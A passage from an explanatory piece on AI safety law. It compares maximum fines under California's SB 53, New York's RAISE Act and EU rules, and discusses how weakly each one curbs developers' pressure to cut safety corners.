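| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny compared with the rewards of winning a race. For a company worth $1 trillion, $1 million is a millionth of its value. The European fines are larger, and a company with annual revenue of $50 billion could have to pay $1.5 billion. The European Commission can also demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk.

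The New York legislature originally went further than California. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the final law followed California's approach of holding companies to their own frameworks.

None of these three laws limits how fast a company may develop AI or requires it to wait for a rival. They could still reduce the pressure to cut corners by holding all the leading developers to a minimum level of safety. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do this only weakly, because a careless company can comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it. The EU law comes closer, because the Commission can judge a company's precautions inadequate even if the company has kept all its promises.
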